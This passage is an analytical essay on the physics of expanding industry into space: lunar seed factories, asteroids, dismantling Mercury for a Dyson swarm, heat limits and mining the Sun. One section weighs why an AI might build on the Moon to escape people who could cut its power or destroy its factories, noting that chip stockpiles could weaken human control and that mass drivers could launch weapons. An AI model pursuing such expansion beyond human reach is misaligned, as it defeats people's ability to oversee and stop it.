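For example, a 10 MW seed that doubled every year would have about 20 GW after 11 years. By then, industry on Earth could have reached 1,200 TW. Moving a thousandth of that industry to the Moon would provide 1.2 TW there, about 60 times as much as the seed would have. The rocket fuel for the move would take about 1% of the Earth's energy supply for a year. An AI might still send a small seed early, because the 65 launches would use few of its resources and it would learn which designs worked.

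The Moon's size also limits how much solar power it can supply. It receives about 12,900 TW of sunlight, so panels with 20% efficiency would have to cover nearly half its surface to supply 1,200 TW. Long before panels covered that much of the Moon, it would be better for lunar factories to launch new ones into space, where they would get continuous sunlight.

### What the AI wants, and who opposes it

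A system that wanted the most computing in the long run would care little whether the Earth or the Moon reached 1,200 TW first, since the Sun emits about 300 billion times as much. It would choose whichever route led to a large industry in space, which probably means growing on the Earth and then exporting factories. But if the lunar route took 27 years instead of 11, the AI would lose only about three billionths of the Sun's remaining energy by waiting, so a patient AI with even slight concern for people might still choose the Moon.

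If the AI valued each year's results 5% less than the previous year's, the same delay would reduce the total value it could achieve by 56%, so it would want to use the Earth.

A system trying to outgrow its rivals quickly would also begin on Earth. If two systems doubled every year, and one started with 20 gigawatts on Earth and the other with 10 megawatts on the Moon, the first would stay 2,000 times as large until it reached a limit. It might still send machines to the Moon early to occupy the best sites. Sonntag argues that only a few polar sites combine nearly continuous sunlight, nearby ice and good launch paths to low Earth orbit. Metzger and colleagues expect whoever starts a self-expanding space industry first to keep its lead. The system might also want an early presence for military reasons, because a mass driver could launch weapons as well as cargo.

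The case for the Moon is strongest for a system that people could obstruct on Earth by cutting its power, blocking its building permits or destroying its factories. Nobody lives on the Moon to interfere. But the seed would have to leave on rockets that people control, and it would need chips from Earth until it could make its own. A stockpile of chips could weaken people's control, because chips are so light.

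People would also have time to respond. A 10 MW seed that doubled every year would take nearly seven years to reach a gigawatt and 21 years to match the world's present energy use of 20 TW. For most of that time it would be a small, visible target, and governments could stop its supplies or attack it. If it doubled every month, they would have less than two years.

### Asteroids

Some asteroids have the carbon, nitrogen and water that the Moon lacks, and others are rich in metal. Their gravity is also very weak. Leaving Ceres, the largest object in the asteroid belt, takes about 0.13 MJ per kilogram, a twentieth of the energy needed to leave the Moon.

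Asteroids are a poor place to begin because of their distance. The most fuel-efficient trip to Ceres takes about 15 months, compared with a few days to the Moon, so a factory there could not get a missing part from Earth quickly. The radio delay and weak sunlight in the asteroid belt would also be drawbacks. Near-Earth asteroids get stronger sunlight, but most are small and come close to Earth only occasionally.

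Metzger and colleagues therefore build on the Moon first. Once factories there can make nearly everything, six ships would carry 72 tonnes of machinery to the asteroid belt, using 1,400 tonnes of propellant. They would move mainly because the asteroids have more of the elements the Moon lacks. The Moon is still the better source of bulk material, since it has about 25 times the mass of the whole belt.

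## What it would take to capture the Sun's output

An industry that used 1,200 TW would have to double its power use another 38 times to use everything the Sun emits. The Earth and the Moon together catch only about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so most of those doublings would have to happen in open space. The usual proposal is a Dyson swarm, a group of collectors orbiting the Sun in such numbers that little light gets past them.

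### Why a swarm and not a shell

The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that a growing civilisation might surround its star. He later replied to readers who had pictured a solid shell that he had meant a "loose collection or swarm of objects" on separate orbits. Wright (2020) explains in *Dyson Spheres* why a shell would fail.

Inside a uniform shell, the gravitational pulls from opposite sides cancel out, so the shell and the Sun exert no net gravitational force on each other. The pressure of sunlight on the shell also cancels out. If a planet's gravity nudged the shell, nothing would bring it back, and it could drift until it hit the Sun.

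A shell would also buckle. A satellite stays in orbit because it moves sideways fast enough to keep missing the Sun, but the poles of a spinning shell stay still, so the Sun's gravity would press them inwards. To resist this, a shell ten metres thick and as dense as water would have to be about a billion times as stiff as carbyne, the strongest known material. Separate collectors in orbit would avoid both problems.

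### Area and mass

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how to build a swarm from the planet Mercury. They place the collectors at about Mercury's distance from the Sun, 57.9 million km. A sphere of that radius has an area of

4π × (5.79 × 10^10 m)² = 4.21 × 10^22 m²

which is more than 80 million times the surface of the Earth. Mercury has a mass of 3.30 × 10^23 kg. If half of it became collectors, each square metre would weigh 3.92 kg, the same as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Much thinner collectors might work.

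| Collector | Mass per square metre | Mass of the swarm | Share of Mercury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron sheet, 0.5 mm | 3.92 kg | 1.65 × 10^23 kg | 50% |
| Plastic solar film, like the one designed for deserts | 100 g | 4.2 × 10^21 kg | 1.3% |
| Iron film, 0.001 mm, without struts | 7.9 g | 3.3 × 10^20 kg | 0.1% |
| Lightest sheet the Sun's gravity can hold | 0.8 g | 3.4 × 10^19 kg | 0.01% |

The last row, from Wright, describes the lightest swarm that sunlight would not push out of the solar system. It would need only about 1% of the mass of the asteroid belt.

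These masses do not include the machines that turn light into electricity. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest using mirrors to focus sunlight on heat engines, with an overall efficiency of one third. The other half of Mercury would then provide 1.3 kg of engine and radiator for each kilowatt. Shubov gives 4 to 5 kg per kilowatt for a suitable turbine alone, so the turbines for the whole swarm would need about 1.7 times Mercury's mass. The engines are therefore harder to provide than the mirrors, and a complete swarm would need either solar cells or much lighter engines than engineers can now design.

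### The timetable for Mercury

Armstrong and Sandberg start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. Sunlight there delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the first steps are as follows:

1. The panels turn a third of the light into about 3 GW of usable power.
2. A tenth of that power throws rock off the planet with mass drivers. Each kilogram takes 9 million joules (MJ), so 33 kg leave every second. The other nine tenths goes on refining or is lost.
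3. Half of the rock is suitable for collectors, which is enough for about 4 square metres a second.
4. Five years after the rock leaves the ground, the finished collectors are in orbit and beaming power back to Mercury, where it lifts more rock.

In the first year, one square kilometre of panels supplies enough energy to lift the rock for 134 square kilometres of collectors. A collector therefore takes under three days to generate as much energy as was used to make and launch it. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury completely would take 31 years and 85 days, and that most of the mass would leave in the final four years.

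The equation for growth with a construction delay, λ = a × e^(−λτ), roughly reproduces this result. With *a* = 134 per year and τ = 5 years, the growth rate λ is 0.98 per year, which gives a doubling time of eight and a half months, and the job takes 36 years. The equation ignores the weakening of Mercury's gravity as the planet shrinks. Including that effect would bring the result closer to 31 years.

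| Change to the assumptions | Years to mine all of Mercury |
|---|---|
| None | 36 |
| First array ten times smaller | 38 |
| A tenth of the power, or a tenth of the share used for lifting | 59 |
| One year from rock to working collector | 10 |
| Ten years | 63 |
| Fifty years | 243 |

The time it takes to turn rock into a working collector matters far more than efficiency, but it is also the number with the least evidence to support it. Armstrong and Sandberg chose five years because it is much longer than Mercury's 88-day orbit. That allows plenty of time to move a collector into place, but it is little guide to how long a collector takes to make.

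Their model also counts the energy that the mines, refineries and launchers use, but not the work of building them. These facilities would have to grow along with the collectors, by about 55 doublings. If that industry doubled every 14 months, as an automated economy on Earth might, it would use up Mercury in about 64 years. Shubov similarly estimates that building a swarm would take about 50 doublings, though that swarm would generate less than 1% of the Sun's output.

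### Enough energy, too much heat

Mercury's gravitational binding energy, the minimum energy needed to pull the planet apart, is 1.80 × 10^30 joules. The Sun emits that much in 79 minutes. If a finished swarm converted a third of the Sun's light to power and used a tenth of that power for lifting material, it would supply this energy in about 40 hours. The sunlight that falls on Mercury would take 340,000 years to supply the same amount, even with perfect machines, so the plan depends on beaming power in from orbit.

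Mirrors alone could not deliver enough power to dismantle Mercury in four years, which would take an average of 1.4 × 10^23 watts. Focused sunlight can never make a target hotter than the Sun's surface, and for a planet of Mercury's size that limits the power delivered to 4.7 × 10^21 watts, one-thirtieth of what is needed. Collectors that first turn the light into electricity and then into laser or microwave beams can exceed this limit, because they leave most of the waste heat in orbit.

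But the power that reaches Mercury also becomes heat there, except for the part used to lift rock. If nine tenths of 1.4 × 10^23 watts became heat at the surface, the ground would have to reach about 13,000 K to radiate it away. That is more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface and too hot for any machine to work.

If the surface instead stayed at 1,000 K, which is already too hot for aluminium, Mercury could radiate about 4 × 10^18 watts. The next table shows how long the mining would take at that rate, allowing for the unusable half of the rock.

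| What the miners remove | If a tenth of the lifting energy becomes heat on Mercury | If nine times the lifting energy does |
|---|---|---|
| Enough rock for the lightest possible swarm | 6 months | 42 years |
| The whole planet | 1,400 years | 125,000 years |

The right-hand column is closest to Armstrong and Sandberg's energy budget with all the refining done on the ground. Refining in orbit would help a great deal, and so would launching the rock hot, because a kilogram that leaves 700 degrees warmer carries away about 0.7 MJ of heat, more than a tenth of the average lifting energy. Fast dismantling therefore isn't ruled out, but it would need launchers that waste very little energy and almost no other industry on the planet. The 31-year figure is best read as a limit set by energy and the assumed delay, and it ignores cooling. A light swarm within a few decades looks much more plausible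 than removing a planet.

### The case for Mars

Jack Smith (2021), in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, prefers Mars to Mercury as a base. Mercury's surface temperature swings between 449 °C and −170 °C. A spacecraft has to change its speed by about 12.6 km/s to enter orbit around Mercury, compared with 2.8 km/s at Mars, and Mercury has no air to help the spacecraft brake. The BepiColombo probe was due to take seven years to reach Mercury orbit, while a NASA orbiter reached Mars in seven months.

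Smith's plan also aims for far less power, 18.5 TW, which is about as much as the world used in 2019 and 5 × 10^-14 of the Sun's output. It would put 5.5 billion mirrors, each 20 metres across, in orbit around Mars to reflect sunlight to stations on the planet's surface, which would beam power to Earth. The project would take about 50 years, including the time to set up a base.

Smith's swarm is about 7 trillion times weaker than Armstrong and Sandberg's but takes longer to build, mainly because of the launchers. Smith assumes that each mass driver launches one mirror every five seconds and that the base adds one mass driver a year. With a single mass driver, the swarm would still be unfinished after 125 years, however much power was available. If the number of mass drivers doubled every year instead, they could launch all the mirrors in about nine years. The difference in build time therefore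 comes mainly from whether the launchers are assumed to multiply, and has little to do with the choice of planet.

Some of Smith's numbers are also wrong. Smith puts Mars 1.88 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, but 1.88 is the length of the Martian year in Earth years. The correct ratio is 1.52, so sunlight there is about 50% stronger than Smith assumes and 3.6 billion mirrors would be enough. Smith also puts the mirrors in orbit at 55 km, where the Martian air would bring them down within minutes, so they would have to orbit much higher.

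The difficulty of reaching Mercury matters mainly for the first shipments, because a self-replicating industry would need few later ones. Sunlight at Mercury is also about 15 times as strong as at Mars.

### Hot collectors and scarce elements

Strong sunlight heats solar cells, which makes them less efficient. Ordinary panels lose 0.3–0.5% of their output for each degree above 25 °C, according to *The Interplanetary Habitable Zone* (2026). In a complete swarm, heat can escape only outwards, so a black collector at Mercury's distance would reach about 360 °C and, at that rate of loss, produce nothing. At the Earth's distance it would reach about 120 °C and lose 29–48% of its output, but the swarm would need 6.7 times the area. Covering that area with a film of 100 grams per square metre would use about 9% of Mercury's mass.

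Common elements could supply most of this. Mercury's surface rock is nearly 30% silicon, with plenty of magnesium and aluminium. Most of the planet's iron is in its core, and the crust is only about 1% iron, so the first collectors would probably not be made of iron. The soil contains 1–3% graphite, which is useful for smelting, and craters near the poles hold at least nine billion tonnes of ice.

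Rarer ingredients would run out. The desert film uses about 0.12 grams of caesium per square metre, so covering the sphere at Mercury's distance would take 5 × 10^18 kg. That is about 80 times what Mercury would contain if it had the same concentration of caesium as the most primitive meteorites. Silicon cells need no caesium but are thicker. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, calculates that a swarm producing 4% of the Sun's output would use 1.3 × 10^23 kg of silicon. All of Mercury's rock probably contains less than a quarter of that. A builder would need much thinner cells, another planet, or engines made from common metals.

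### Crowded orbits

Collectors in a swarm would shade one another. If they moved at random and had the same total area as a complete sphere around the Sun, they would catch only 63% of its light, according to a formula in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023). Catching 99% would take 4.6 times that area, so a builder could save material by stopping well short of complete coverage.

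Collisions are a worse problem. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, estimates that an unguided, randomly arranged swarm would have about one collision per collector within two months at the Earth's distance, or about two weeks at Mercury's. A chain of collisions like the one feared in low Earth orbit could then destroy the swarm in days. Sorting the orbits into belts makes collisions gentler but does not delay them once the collectors begin to drift off course.

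A swarm that could steer could avoid this. The pull of the planets changes orbits slowly, over 100,000 years or more at the Earth's distance, and the collectors would have ample power for corrections. *Dust to Dust* (Lacki, 2026) also describes a proposal by McInnes in which very light collectors float at high latitudes on the pressure of sunlight. But a software fault or a war that disabled the steering for a few weeks could ruin the swarm, so a cautious builder might leave wide gaps between collectors, since at 1% coverage the two months become 16 years.

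Astronomers have looked for the infrared glow of swarms around other stars. Wright mentions a search of 384 nearby Sun-like stars that found no good candidates. This is very weak evidence that swarms are impractical, since there may be nobody around those stars to build one, and an abandoned swarm would soon turn to dust.

### Sunlight and temperature on the Earth

To keep full daylight on the Earth, a complete swarm at Mercury's distance would need a gap about 430,000 km in radius, or 14 millionths of the sphere's area. The gap would have to follow the Earth around the Sun once a year, but the collectors would orbit every 88 days and so keep crossing it. Each collector could turn edge-on as it passes between the Earth and the Sun. A collector orbiting in the Earth's plane would do this for about six and a half hours every 116 days, and lose around 0.2% of its output.

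The harder problem is the swarm's waste heat. If the swarm caught 1% of the Sun's output and radiated it evenly in all directions as infrared, the Earth would receive an extra 3.4 watts per square metre, averaged over its surface. Assuming a climate sensitivity of 3 °C, this would eventually warm the planet by nearly 3 °C if the collectors blocked none of the Earth's sunlight, or by about 0.8 °C if they dimmed it by 1%.

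A swarm that left a gap for daylight but caught 6% of the Sun's output would add about 20 watts of heat per square metre to the Earth, enough to start a runaway greenhouse effect in some climate models. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the air would absorb part of the infrared far above the ground. Even so, the gap would probably protect the Earth only during early construction. If the swarm doubled every eight and a half months, it would grow from 1% to complete coverage in less than five years.

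The AI could send most of the heat away from the plane of the Earth's orbit by facing its radiators north and south, although in a dense swarm other collectors would be in the way. The AI could also shade the Earth just enough to balance the infrared, but this would make days dimmer and harvests smaller.

Peters would instead build the collectors beyond the Earth's orbit, at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, so that they never came between the Earth and the Sun. A complete sphere there would trap too much heat around the Earth. A partial sphere that produces 4% of the Sun's output would cover 22% of the full sphere, according to pv magazine, and warm the Earth by less than 3 °C. Peters works from the conservation of energy, so the estimate probably leaves out the extra water vapour and melting ice that would increase the warming. The design also needs about 30 times as much area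 as one that covers the same fraction of a sphere at Mercury's distance.

### Taking matter from the Sun

In online discussions of AI, some people expect a superintelligence to go further and take the Sun apart, perhaps within 10,000 years. The Sun is mostly hydrogen, which machines could store and fuse as needed, but it also contains heavier elements weighing about 4,500 times as much as the Earth. If the number of operations a computer can perform depends on its total mass and energy, as in Lloyd's limit, the Sun is by far the largest nearby supply of material for computing. But no practical machine comes close to that limit, so it is a weak reason to want the Sun's mass soon.

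Proposals for mining the Sun would use strong magnetic fields to draw gas off its surface. Lifting a kilogram clear of the Sun takes about 190,000 MJ, roughly 21,000 times as much energy as lifting it clear of Mercury. Perfectly efficient machines using the Sun's entire output could lift gas equal to a fifth of Mercury's mass in a year, and would take about 16 million years to remove half the Sun.

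Fusion could supply the energy faster, because fusing one kilogram of hydrogen releases enough to lift about 3,300 more out of the Sun. But removing half the Sun within 10,000 years would take about 1,600 times its present output. Even if only a tenth of that became waste heat, the machines would have to shed 160 times as much heat as the Sun does now, which would require radiators with 160 times the area of a complete swarm at the same temperature. The 10,000-year forecast therefore assumes a way around this heat problem, which nobody has solved even for Mercury.

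Others object that people would want to keep the Sun. Defenders of the idea reply that artificial light could replace sunlight on Earth using less than a billionth of the Sun's output. A slower compromise would remove two thirds of the Sun's mass and store the hydrogen. The small remaining star would burn for hundreds of billions of years, but so dimly that Earth would have to move closer or rely on mirrors.
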